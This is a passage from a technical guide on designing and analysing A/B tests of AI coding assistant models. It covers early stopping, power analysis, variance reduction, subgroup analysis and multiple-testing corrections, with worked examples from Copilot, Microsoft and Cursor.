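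Reading such a plot by eye is unreliable because each day's estimate is noisy. In the msn.com test, the confidence interval for total clicks on the first day overlapped with those of almost every other day. Plotting the effect by days since each person's first exposure makes novelty easier to see, but people who reach a fifth day of use are likely to be the keenest. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore test whether the gap between the groups changes from one period to another. With their method, a seasonal change in the effect can look like learning. An older method avoids this by giving a third group the candidate a week late, then comparing new and experienced users of the candidate in the same week, but it needs more participants and a more complicated set-up.

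Discarding early days makes sense when the effect has clearly settled. Suppose the candidate raises acceptances by 10%, 7%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 3% and 3% on seven successive days. The average is 5%, but the lasting gain appears to be 3%. The plan should state in advance how many days to drop from both groups, and at least one complete week of data should remain. If the effect is still changing at the end, the test should run longer. Checks for harm should include the early days, because all users will go through the same adjustment after launch.

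### Outcomes that arrive late

When a window closes, some developers are still working on changes they started during it. Suppose the time from starting a change to submitting it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of μ working days, and developers start changes evenly through a window of *T* working days. A change started with *s* days left has a probability of 1 − e^(−*s*/μ) of reaching submission in time. Averaging this over all values of *s* from 0 to *T* gives

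share observed = 1 − (μ/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/μ)).

With a mean of 3 days, a window of 7 working days captures about 61% of eventual submissions, and a window of 14 working days captures about 79%. A calendar week, which has only 5 working days, captures 51%.

Suppose the candidate reduces the mean time between starting and submitting a change from 3 days to 2.7 but does not affect how many changes developers start or eventually submit. More of the treatment group's changes will be submitted before the measurement window closes, so the candidate will appear to increase the number of submissions.

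| Which submissions count | Control | Candidate | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those within a 7-working-day window | 61.3% | 64.3% | +4.9% |
| Those within a 14-working-day window | 78.8% | 80.8% | +2.6% |
| Those within 15 working days of each change's start | 99.3% | 99.6% | +0.3% |

Lengthening the window reduces the error, but adding a follow-up period nearly eliminates it. The analyst selects the changes that developers started during the window and gives each one the same time to reach submission. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, similarly suggests observing every patient for a fixed period, such as three months, when tumours take weeks to respond to treatment.

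Developers should keep their assigned model throughout the follow-up, or some will finish their work with the other one. With a window of 7 working days and a follow-up of 15, the test lasts 22 working days, or more than four weeks. The starting point must be something the model is unlikely to affect. Opening a pull request would be a poor choice if the candidate model led developers to open them earlier. Faster submission is still a benefit, and the company can measure it by comparing how long each change took.

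Counting every submission in the window, including work that began before the test, reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the 7-day example, the apparent increase would be about 3% if the candidate sped up only new work.

### Changes during the test

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and the provider may update it without changing its name. The company running the test should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, record the version that produced each answer, and send both models the same few prompts every day to detect unannounced changes.

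Changing the model, prompt or client during the measurement window can make the overall result meaningless. Suppose the candidate lowers acceptances by 4% for four days, then an engineer corrects its prompt and the corrected version raises them by 6% for three days. The average over the week is about +0.3%, which describes neither version. The last three days are weak evidence for launching the corrected version, because they cover only part of a week and some developers may still distrust the candidate.

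If a change reaches only one group, the company should usually start again with a new random sample. If it reaches both groups, the company can report the periods before and after it separately and base its decision on the one that matches the product it plans to launch, provided that period covers a full week. It shouldn't choose a period because it favours the candidate. A security fix should go out immediately, even if it ruins the test.

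### Checking the results early

People will want to check which model is ahead while the data are still arriving. If the company plans to stop and declare a winner whenever p falls below 0.05, each additional check raises the probability of a false positive. Pocock calculates how quickly that probability grows when the checks are equally spaced and the treatments are equally good.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate with a threshold of 0.05 at each look | Threshold at each look for a 5% rate overall |
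|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Pocock illustrates the stricter thresholds with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis, but it is above the threshold of 0.0158 for a trial with five.

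Stopping early for success also exaggerates the improvement. If the true gain is 2% and the interval's half-width on day two is 6 percentage points, the test can stop for success that day only if the measured gain exceeds 6%.

The simplest way to avoid false positives from repeated testing is to fix the end date and test for success once. Sequential methods adjust the significance thresholds to allow earlier decisions. Group sequential tests, such as Pocock's, divide the permitted false-positive rate among a limited number of looks at the data. Always-valid tests, which Johari and Pekelis (2015) developed for A/B testing in *Always Valid Inference*, allow any number of looks and don't require a planned sample size. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no true effect, running a test after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary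 p-values produced far too many false positives, while the always-valid method kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

Always-valid tests pay for this flexibility with lower power. In Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, a simulation with 500 users per group and 14 looks had these results for a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

| Method | Power |
|---|---|
| Group sequential test, with the final sample size planned correctly | 90–93% |
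| Ordinary test, with the 5% threshold divided by 14 | 75% |
| Always-valid tests | 67–72% |

A single test at the end would have had about 94% power, so the group sequential test lost very little power. But the group sequential test's power fell to 72–83% when the team had planned for 750 users per group and got only 500.

Standard sequential tests assume that each person's result stays fixed once it enters the analysis. Many coding metrics break this assumption. For example, a developer's total of accepted suggestions keeps growing after the first look at the data. According to Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*, this can substantially raise the false-positive rate even with a sequential test. Measuring each developer over the same fixed period, such as their first seven days, solves the problem. But if everyone starts on the same day,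 no results are available until that period ends.

Sequential methods also don't correct for missing weekdays, novelty effects or late submissions. For a test of one or two weeks, a fixed end date is usually better for deciding whether the candidate has succeeded.

### Stopping for harm

Harm is a better reason to stop early, because continuing the test leaves the treatment group with a bad tool. The Copilot teams stopped testing 4 of their 24 candidates early, mostly after interim results showed clear regressions. All four were among the 14 candidates in Phase 1, and the 10 in Phase 2 ran to the end.

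A tool that causes harm in a trial can sometimes be fixed and retested. Meta ran a randomised safety trial of the tool in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* and found that reviews took over 5% longer, because reviewers were checking the AI's fixes as well as the original code. Engineers then collapsed the fixes for everyone except the code's author, and a second trial found no slowdown.

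Wrongly stopping a test early for success may give every developer a model that is no better than the old one, while wrongly stopping early for harm means the company loses a good candidate or has to repeat the test. Stopping early only for harm also can't increase the chance of shipping a bad model, because it gives the candidate no extra opportunity to pass.

Even so, the thresholds for harm shouldn't be too loose. With five looks at the 5% level, about 7% of harmless candidates would show a significant regression on a given guardrail, and about 25% would show one on at least one of four unrelated guardrails. A company can stop a test at once for crashes or security faults but require much stronger evidence for a fall in acceptances.

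Whoever checks for harm should keep the other interim results private. Pocock warns that seeing them can change how investigators behave, especially when a difference is interesting but not yet significant. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends having an independent committee do these checks where possible. In a test of a coding model, the separate person or automatic alert that keeps analysts blind would probably be enough.

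## Using power analysis to decide whether the test is long enough

A test that covers whole weeks and gives developers time to finish their work can still be too small to give a useful answer. Before starting the test, the company should calculate how large an improvement it could reliably detect. A test's power is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

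### The formula for two groups

Suppose each group has *n* developers, and the standard deviation between developers is σ. The standard error of the difference between the group means is σ√(2/*n*), and the result is significant if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will land above that threshold half of the time and below it the other half, so the power is only 50%. The true effect has to be larger to be detected more often. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which puts it 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Dividing by the mean gives the effect in relative terms:

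minimum detectable relative effect ≈ 2.8 × CV × √(2/*n*),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

In the first example, 5,000 developers per group accepted an average of about 50 suggestions each, with a standard deviation of 40. The coefficient of variation is 0.8, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.8 × √(2/5,000), or 4.5%. If the candidate raised acceptances by 4%, the test would detect it about 71% of the time.

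Google's test had 29,000 developers, or 14,500 per group if the split was equal. With a CV of 1, a test of that size can detect an effect of 2.8 × √(2/14,500), or 3.3%. With a CV of 2, it can detect 6.6%. Count metrics can easily have a CV above 1. If half of the developers never accept a suggestion, and the counts for the other half have a CV of 1, the CV across all developers is about 1.7.

Kini and colleagues write that their power analysis found seven working days long enough for most key metrics. They don't say what effect size they assumed, and without it the finding means little, because any test has enough power to detect a large enough effect.

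Rearranging the formula gives the number of developers needed in each group to detect a relative effect *d*:

*n* ≈ 15.7 × CV² / *d*².

With a CV of 1, a 4% effect requires about 9,800 developers per group, a 2% effect about 39,000, and a 1% effect about 157,000. Halving the effect quadruples the number required. The same rule applies to repeated runs of a benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites a power analysis for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where detecting a gain of 2 percentage points took about 9 runs and a gain of 1 point about 36. In the paper's own experiment, agents edited the code that trains a flight-delay predictor. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. With three runs of each, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons.

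The multiplier of 2.8 applies to 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Raising power to 90% increases the multiplier to 3.24, which requires 34% more developers. If the company instead keeps 80% power but divides the 5% false-positive rate equally among 12 metrics, the multiplier rises to 3.7, which requires 75% more developers.

The formula assumes two equal groups with similar variances, developers who don't affect one another, a single analysis at the end, and an estimate that is roughly normal. An unequal split makes the estimate less precise. If 10% of the 29,000 developers got the candidate, the smallest detectable effect at a CV of 1 would rise from 3.3% to 5.5%. If the test randomises whole teams, the analyst has to multiply the variance by the design effect.

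### What extra days buy

Running a test for twice as long gives twice as much data, but doesn't have the same effect as doubling the number of developers. Some of the variation is between people, since one developer accepts five times as many suggestions as another every week. The rest is day-to-day variation in each person's work. Extra days average out only the second kind. If σ_b is the standard deviation between developers' long-run averages and σ_w is the standard deviation of one developer's results from day to day, then over *D* days

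variance of a developer's daily average ≈ σ_b² + σ_w² / *D*.

Suppose the mean is 1, σ_b is 1 and σ_w is 2, with 14,500 developers per group. Over 7 days the variance is 1 + 4/7 = 1.57, so the CV is 1.25 and the detectable effect is 4.1%.

| Length of test | CV | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.24 | 7.4% |
| 7 days | 1.25 | 4.1% |
| 14 days | 1.13 | 3.7% |
| 28 days | 1.07 | 3.5% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 3.3% |

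Most of the precision comes from the first week of testing, and a second week adds very little. Running the test for 14 days instead of 7 improves precision as much as running it for 7 days with 22% more developers. Doubling the number of developers in a one-week test would lower the smallest detectable effect to 2.9%, which no test with the original number of developers could achieve, however long it ran.

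A second week helps more when a metric mostly varies from day to day. Code submissions could be an example, since even a productive developer submits nothing on many days. With σ_b = 0.5 and σ_w = 3, the detectable effect over 7 days is again 4.1%, but a second week lowers it to 3.1%.

The calculation assumes that each day's variation is independent of the next. But a developer who is busy writing new code on Tuesday is probably still doing so on Wednesday, so neighbouring days carry some of the same information and extra days help less than the formula predicts. The calculation also treats weekdays and weekends alike, and assumes that the model's effect is constant throughout. The analyst can avoid the first two assumptions by adding up each developer's results in old logs over one week and over two, and calculating the CV for each length directly.

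A longer window can also add developers, especially for a public product, where new users sign up and occasional users return. At a company that tests on its own staff, most of the people who will ever use the assistant appear in the first week. If the number of participants grows by 30% in the second week, the √(2/*n*) part of the formula shrinks by 12%. But the late arrivals are mostly light users who have had little time to accumulate results, so they raise the CV and offset some of that reduction. If the metric already counts every assigned developer, including those whose value is zero, *n* doesn't grow.

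### Recovering power from a published interval

Reports rarely give standard deviations, but a reader who has the confidence interval doesn't need them. The half-width of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors and the detectable effect is 2.80, so

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 / 1.96 × half-width = 1.43 × half-width.

The table applies this to the final Phase 1 test and the Phase 2 test of the new model with its four client changes, both from *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. All figures are in percent.

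| Metric | Phase 1 half-width | Phase 1 detectable effect | Phase 2 half-width | Phase 2 detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted per user | 9.35 | 13.4 | 7.41 | 10.6 |
| Suggestions dismissed per user | 19.10 | 27.3 | 9.85 | 14.1 |
| ARC, 5 minutes | 9.56 | 13.7 | 6.00 | 8.6 |
| Recurring engagement | 4.31 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 3.6 |
| Time to display | 1.98 | 2.8 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
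| Output tokens | 1.54 | 2.2 | 1.43 | 2.0 |

The Phase 1 test could detect small changes in speed and token use, but would often have missed a 10% change in acceptances or a 20% change in dismissals, so whether it had enough power depends on the metric. Differences between users explain much of this contrast. Some people accept hundreds of times as many suggestions as others, whereas response times vary much less because everyone uses similar servers.

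The 2.2% detectable effect for output tokens is probably too low. The error in a relative change scales with the ratio of the two means, and the treatment group's mean was 41% of the control's. If token counts had the same CV in both groups, the half-width for a change near zero would have been about 1.54 / 0.41 = 3.75, and the detectable effect about 5.4%. Dismissals had risen by 16%, so the same correction lowers their detectable effect from 27% to about 24%. It makes little difference to the other metrics.

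Low power exaggerates significant results in the same way as stopping early for success. If the true improvement in acceptances were 3%, the Phase 1 test would find a significant improvement about 9% of the time, and every one of those estimates would be at least three times the true size. The Copilot teams chose which models to ship using the same experiments that they report, and they acknowledge that this can inflate the effects. A company that uses someone else's published gain to plan its own test is therefore likely to make the test too small. If the published gain is 6% and the true one is 3%, the test needs four times as many developers as planned.

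### Ruling out a loss

A company can use the same arithmetic to plan a non-inferiority test. In Phase 1, accepted suggestions changed by −2.63% ± 9.35, so a 12% loss was still possible.

Suppose the Copilot teams had wanted to rule out a loss of 5%. The candidate passes if the lower end of the interval is above −5%, which means the estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors above −5%. If there is no true difference, the estimate is centred on zero, so by the same reasoning as before the margin must equal 2.80 standard errors for 80% power. The standard error would have to be 5 / 2.80 = 1.79 percentage points. The actual one was 9.35 / 1.96 = 4.77, and since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, the test would need

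(4.77 / 1.79)² ≈ 7.1

times as many. With the number it had, an equally good candidate would have passed only about 18% of the time.

The number of users needed depends heavily on the true difference. If the candidate is 1% worse, which the company would accept, only 4 points of the margin remain and the test needs about 11 times as many users. It needs 20 times as many if the candidate is 2% worse, and 5 times as many if it is 1% better. Assuming no difference is therefore optimistic for a smaller, cheaper model that the company expects to be slightly worse.

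Widening the margin is the easiest way to make the test feasible. Ruling out a 10% loss would take 1.8 times as many users instead of 7.1 times. But the margin should be based on the largest loss the company would accept, and a team that sets it by what the test can detect may approve a model whose losses cancel out the savings. Some analysts use a 90% interval instead, which raises the chance of passing a candidate whose true loss equals the margin from 2.5% to 5%. This reduces the number of users needed from 7.1 times as many to 5.6 times.

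The Copilot teams did not set a numerical margin. Their stated policy was to delay deployment when the results were too uncertain to rule out regressions, which leaves the size of an unacceptable regression to judgement. The Phase 1 evidence would not have been enough under a 5% margin for acceptances.

Most decision rules have several conditions, and the chance of meeting all of them is lower than the chance of meeting any single one. The plan shown earlier has a target and three guardrails. If each has 80% power and their errors are unrelated, a candidate that should pass has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 95% power for each, which takes 62% more developers.

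### Adjusting for behaviour before the test

Much of the variation between developers existed before the test and is unrelated to the model. Someone who accepted 400 suggestions last month will probably accept many this month with either model. The analyst can use this history to remove part of the variation, an adjustment usually called CUPED (controlled experiment using pre-experiment data).

Let *Y* be a developer's result during the test and *X* the same metric for that developer before it. The analyst replaces *Y* with

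*Y* − θ(*X* − average *X*), where θ = covariance of *X* and *Y* / variance of *X*.

Suppose developers averaged 50 accepted suggestions a week before the test, and θ is 0.6. A developer who averaged 80 before the test and accepts 90 during it gets an adjusted score of 90 − 0.6 × (80 − 50) = 72. A developer who averaged 20 before and accepts 30 during the test gets 30 − 0.6 × (20 − 50) = 48. The adjustment narrows the gap between them from 60 to 24.

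Random assignment gives both groups the same expected history, so the adjustment doesn't favour either. The variance of *Y* − θ*X* is var(*Y*) − 2θ cov(*X*, *Y*) + θ² var(*X*). Substituting the value of θ above, which makes this as small as possible, leaves

adjusted variance = var(*Y*) × (1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 25%. With 0.7 it falls by 49%, which is worth about as much as doubling the number of developers.

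Adjustment also changes how much a longer test helps. In the example with σ_b = 1 and σ_w = 2, suppose the analyst adjusts using four weeks of earlier data.

| Length of test | Detectable effect without adjustment | Detectable effect with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 14 days | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 28 days | 3.5% | 1.7% |

Stable differences between developers cause most of the noise in an unadjusted comparison, and running the test longer doesn't remove them. Adjustment removes most of these differences and leaves mainly daily variation, which a longer test does reduce. A two-week test with adjustment can detect an effect about half as large as a one-week test can without it.

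Microsoft uses this method at Bing and MSN, where some of the most important metrics are noisy and hard to move. Without it, these metrics had appeared flat, so the changes wrongly seemed to add no value. The written plan should specify the adjustment and the period it uses.

The history must come entirely from before the test. Adjusting for something the model can influence, such as the number of suggestions shown during the test, can remove part of the effect along with the noise. New employees have no history, so the analyst needs a rule for them that applies equally to both groups, such as giving them the average *X*. The method is less useful when work changes from month to month, because *r* is low.

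### Capping extreme values

The Copilot teams capped accepted and retained characters, which improves precision by limiting the influence of a few people. In the earlier example, one developer accepted 2 million characters, while the other 5,000 developers in the group averaged 2,000 characters each. If the others' standard deviation is 3,000 and the second group has no outlier, that one person raises the minimum detectable effect from 8.4% to about 57%. A cap of 35,000 characters lowers it to 8.5%.

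A lower cap removes more noise but also hides more of the effect on heavy users. The team should choose the cap before the test by checking in past data how many developers exceed it and what share of all accepted code they account for.

### Analysing only the people the change could affect

Some changes affect only a few of the developers in a test. Suppose a change helps 10% of developers by 10% and does nothing for the rest, and the two sets of developers otherwise have the same average and spread. Across all 14,500 developers in each group, the average effect is only 1%, below the 3.3% that the test can detect. Among the 1,450 affected developers in each group, the effect is 10% and the detectable effect is 10.4%, so the test has nearly 80% power. In general, if a share *q* of developers is affected, analysing only those developers reduces the total number of developers the test needs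 by a factor of 1/*q*.

This method, called triggered analysis, only works if the analyst can find the same kind of people in both groups. Microsoft describes a test of a weather forecast in Bing's search results. The first analysis found no effect, because most people in the test never searched for the weather. The team could identify the affected treatment users because Bing had shown them a forecast, but control users had seen none. The team therefore had the system log, for every control search, whether it would have shown a forecast, which Microsoft calls counterfactual logging. Checking every request can slow the product down, so Microsoft suggests running the check separately from the response to the user, or using a looser rule that includes some unaffected people. A sample ratio mismatch among the selected users suggests that the logging has missed some affected users.

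A small overall effect can hide a larger one in a subgroup, as it did in a test by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Both groups' agents used the same model and could search a codebase for exact text with grep, but the treatment group's agent also had semantic search, which finds code by its meaning. Cursor announced in November 2025 that semantic search improved code retention and reduced dissatisfied requests. According to turbopuffer, which supplies the database behind the feature, retention rose by 0.3% overall but by 2.6% in large codebases, and dissatisfied requests fell by 2.2%. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, puts the threshold for a large codebase at 1,000 files.

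If semantic search made no difference in smaller codebases, the two retention figures imply that large ones accounted for about 0.3 / 2.6, or 12%, of the data. With a CV of 1, detecting a 0.3% effect would take about 1.7 million developers per group. Detecting a 2.6% effect would take about 23,000 developers with large codebases per group, whom Cursor could find among roughly 200,000 developers per group. Retention rates may well have a smaller CV, which would reduce all of these sample sizes by the same factor.

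The 2.6% should be read with some caution because turbopuffer has a commercial interest in the result and gives no confidence intervals. The difference between the two figures could be partly chance. A company that tried thresholds of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 files after seeing the data would tend to find one with an impressive effect. Selecting by codebase size is otherwise sound if the company uses the size recorded before the test, because the treatment can't have changed it.

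Codebase size is also only a rough guide to which requests the change affects. As AI Engineer points out, the overall figure includes requests that had little use for semantic search, and the same must be true within large codebases. According to Cursor's documentation, its agent uses grep when a developer names a specific symbol, and semantic search helps with questions such as where the code handles authentication. A finer analysis would log when each control agent would first have used semantic search if it had been available, and count everything the developer did from then on. Later requests can't be treated as separate triggers, because by then the two agents have given different answers and the developers may be asking different questions.

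This method is less useful for comparing two whole models, because nearly every answer differs. It is more useful when the candidate handles only certain work, such as one programming language, and the production model handles the rest. The company should also report the effect across all developers, because a 10% improvement for 10% of them may not justify the cost of running a second model.

### Ratio metrics

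As noted earlier, an analyst can't treat suggestions as independent when the company randomises developers. An acceptance rate also needs its own variance formula, because the pooled rate is *R* = total accepted / total shown, and both totals vary by chance. The delta method approximates this ratio by a straight line around its average. For a developer who saw *x* suggestions and accepted *y*, the analyst calculates *y* − *Rx*, the number accepted beyond what the group's rate would predict. Then

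variance of *R* ≈ variance of (*y* − *Rx*) / (*n* × average *x*²),

where "average *x*²" is the square of the average number shown. The square root of this variance, divided by *R*, is the relative standard error. If the two groups are similar, √2 × 2.8 times that figure gives the minimum detectable effect.

Suppose each of 14,500 developers in a group sees 200 suggestions and accepts 30% of them on average, and developers' underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the group's rate is then about 0.127 points, and the detectable effect is about 1.7%, roughly half of the 3.3% for a count with a CV of 1. The effect is smaller because dividing by the number of suggestions shown removes much of the difference between heavy and light users. Even so, a team should choose a rate as its target metric only if it describes the benefit the team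 wants.

### The smallest effect worth acting on

The power calculation should use the smallest effect that would change the company's decision. If the company would switch models for a 3% gain in acceptances, the test should be able to detect 3%, even if the engineers expect 6%. A test designed to detect a 6% gain with 80% power has only 29% power to detect a 3% gain, so it would miss a real 3% gain most of the time.

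A team can start with costs when choosing the smallest effect the test should detect. Suppose the candidate costs $30,000 a month more to run, and the company values each 1% increase in accepted suggestions at $15,000 a month. A gain below 2% wouldn't cover the extra cost, so a test that could detect 0.5% would be larger than necessary. The value of an accepted suggestion is hard to estimate, but even a rough figure is a better basis for sizing the test than the effect the team hopes to see.

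The company should also do the calculation before the test. Once the results are in, some analysts put the observed effect into the power formula, find that the test had low power, and conclude that a larger test would probably have succeeded. The number they calculate adds nothing to the p-value, because both depend only on how many standard errors the estimate is from zero:

| p-value | Estimate in standard errors | "Observed" power |
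|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 80% |

The first row is the Phase 1 result for accepted suggestions. Any non-significant result has an observed power below about 50%, even in a test with a million developers, so low observed power is not evidence that the test was too small. The calculation also assumes that the true effect equals the observed one, −2.63%, although the interval ran from a serious loss to a useful gain.

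Multiplying a published half-width by 1.43 avoids this fault because it uses the test's precision rather than the observed effect. The result shows how large an effect the test could detect. The confidence interval is a better guide to what the company learned about this particular candidate.

### From old data to a decision

The company can carry out the whole calculation before anyone uses the candidate:

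1. Take the logs from a recent period of the same length as the planned test, with no holiday or release freeze. Apply the planned eligibility rule, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of every target and guardrail metric. Calculate each metric's correlation with the preceding weeks as well.
2. Write down the smallest gain worth acting on for the target, and the largest acceptable loss for each guardrail.
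3. Use the formula to find the minimum detectable effect for each metric, with any adjustment for earlier behaviour. Allow for whole-team assignment and for developers who switch models.
4. If the metric is very skewed, the groups are small or the decision rule has several conditions, check the answer by simulation.
5. Compare the result with the effects from step 2, then run the test as planned, extend it, enlarge it or abandon it.

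To simulate the test, the analyst randomly splits the developers in the old logs into two groups and adds an artificial effect to one, for example by multiplying each person's accepted suggestions by 1.03. They then apply the planned caps, adjustment and decision rule, and record whether the candidate passes. After 1,000 different splits, the share of passes estimates the power, to within about 2.5 percentage points if the power is near 80%. The simulation accounts for skewed data and correlated metrics without extra formulas. Multiplying everyone's results by the same number assumes that the candidate helps all developers by the same proportion. If the analyst suspects that it mainly helps a few, they can put the whole effect on those developers and see whether the power changes.

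Suppose a company has 3,000 developers, 1,500 in each group, and the same variances as in the duration example. A one-week test could detect a gain as small as 12.8%, and a two-week test 11.6%. Adjusting for four weeks of earlier data lowers those figures to 8.5% and 6.6%. To detect a 5% gain, the company should extend the adjusted test to about five weeks, because it has no more developers to add. If only some of its developers were taking part, it would do better to add the rest, which would give a result sooner and reduce the error from both kinds of variation.

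If the company needs to detect a 2% effect, no test would be long enough, because even an unlimited one with that adjustment could only detect 3.6%. The company could look for a more sensitive metric that still reflects the benefit it wants, or wait and combine several improvements into one candidate with a larger expected effect. It could also run the test only to catch serious harm, with a limit of perhaps 10%, and choose between the models on cost, benchmarks and the opinions of staff who have tried both. In that case, the plan should say that the test can't show which model is better.

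## Analysing the results and deciding whether to ship

When the measurement window closes, the analyst should work in a fixed order, so that an exciting result can't influence which data they keep:

1. Check the group sizes, the logs and the model version each developer received. If something is wrong, find the cause before looking at any outcome.
2. Calculate one value per developer for each metric, using the planned caps and adjustments.
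3. Subtract the control mean from the treatment mean and calculate the 95% confidence interval.
4. Compare the target metric with the plan.
5. Compare each guardrail with its limit.
6. Look at subgroups, such as people who mainly write Java.

Subgroup analysis comes last because there are many subgroups. If the two models are equally good, an analyst who examines 20 subgroups will find one significant difference on average. Even results for a subgroup named in the plan are easy to misread. Suppose acceptances rise by 6% ± 5 among Java developers and by 2% ± 5 among Python developers. Only the Java result is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 4% ± 7.1, so there is little evidence that the candidate helps Java developers more than Python developers.

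### One value per developer

As noted earlier, treating a developer's requests as independent makes the standard error too small, because requests from the same person are alike.

Suppose each group has 100 developers, and each developer sees 1,000 suggestions. They accept 30% on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An analyst who treats all 100,000 suggestions in each group as independent gets a standard error of

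√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100,000) = 0.2 percentage points.

An analyst who calculates one rate per developer gets

√(2 × 0.15² / 100) = 2.1 percentage points.

The smaller standard error is a tenth of the true one. An analyst who used it would find a significant difference between two identical models about 85% of the time. Collecting 10,000 suggestions from each developer would make the problem worse, because the false standard error would keep shrinking while the true one hardly changed.

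*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* aggregates almost every metric by user. The exception is the share of displayed suggestions that came from the client's cache, which it calculates over all suggestions. That share rose by 9.38% ± 0.87 in the final Phase 2 test, an interval that is too narrow if it treats suggestions as independent.

### Testing many metrics

A test with 12 metrics gives chance 12 opportunities to produce a significant result. If the metrics are independent and the candidate has no effect on any of them, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

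1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Copilot's 12 metrics overlap, since code that survives for 5 minutes has also survived for 30 seconds. The chance of at least one false positive among them is therefore probably lower than the 46% for 12 independent metrics, but still well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, however the metrics are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of significant results that are false positives. The analyst sorts the 12 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th with *k*/12 × 0.05, and finds the last one that passes. That result and all those before it count as significant.

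The table applies both methods to the Phase 2 test of the new model with its client changes.

| Metric | Change | p-value | Bonferroni, 5% | False-discovery rate, 5% | False-discovery rate, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to display | −11.00% | < 0.0001 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Time to produce a response | −5.18% | < 0.0001 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Recurring engagement | +2.93% | 0.022 | No | No | Significant |
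| Suggestions dismissed | −10.06% | 0.045 | No | No | Significant |
| Suggestions ignored | +5.64% | 0.068 | No | No | No |

The latency gains remain significant after every correction. Recurring engagement has the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.0217, which is slightly above its false-discovery threshold of 0.0208. The evidence for fewer dismissals is weaker still, yet the report's abstract presents the 10.06% fall as the main Phase 2 result, and the caveat doesn't appear until the introduction.

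False-discovery control suits exploratory work, where a few false leads would do little harm. The Copilot teams used it to search for links between offline benchmarks and live results. It is less suitable for a launch decision because very low p-values on some metrics relax the threshold for the others. Dismissals could pass at the 10% level because time to display and three other metrics had p-values near zero. A company that cares about dismissals needs to know whether that particular result is real.

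Naming one primary metric before the test avoids most of the multiple-testing problem. The analyst can test that metric at 0.05, with no loss of power, and use the others as guardrails or as ideas for later tests. If the Copilot teams had made dismissals their only primary metric in Phase 2, p = 0.045 would have been significant, although the confidence interval would still have ranged from a 20% fall to a 0.2% fall. But their stated goal was to maintain performance across all the guardrails, so they can't treat dismissals as the sole primary metric after the fact.

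Guardrails need a different correction from targets. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses. It recommends shipping a change only if:

- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test;
- no metric is significantly worse;
- no check on the quality of the experiment fails.

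Any one success metric can satisfy the first condition, so the analyst divides the 5% among the success metrics. The guardrails don't need a stricter threshold, because a harmful candidate would have to pass all of them, but they do need more power, for the reason given earlier. The last two conditions can also block a good candidate by chance. With one success metric, three guardrails and a total false-alarm rate of 5% for those two conditions, Schultzberg and colleagues' formula requires about 96% power for each success and guardrail test to reach 80% power overall.

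The second and third conditions can conflict. If a guardrail's limit is a 5% loss and its interval runs from −3% to −1%, the candidate is within the limit but significantly worse. Spotify's rule would block it, which is sensible when a company wants a better product. But a company that is replacing a model to save money has already decided that a 3% loss is acceptable. The company should specify in the plan which condition takes priority.

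### Choosing among many candidates

Testing many candidates creates the same problem as testing many metrics. If a company tests 24 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current model, the best one will appear about 1.95 standard errors better by luck. This bias is known as the winner's curse. The standard error for accepted suggestions in the final Phase 2 test was 3.8%, so a winner chosen on that metric could show a gain of about 7.4% without being any better. For time to display, the standard error was only 0.57%, which makes the equivalent bias about 1.1%, so the winner's curse probably explains little of the measured 11% reduction.

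Copilot's bias is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The teams tested their 24 candidates over two phases with different controls, and judged each one on several metrics and on staff testing instead of picking the highest score. Both shipped models were the last candidates tested in their phase. But some bias remains because the reported effects come from the tests that decided which models shipped. Testing many candidates also weakens the guardrails. If a slightly worse model has a 20% chance of getting through one test, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten such models will get through.

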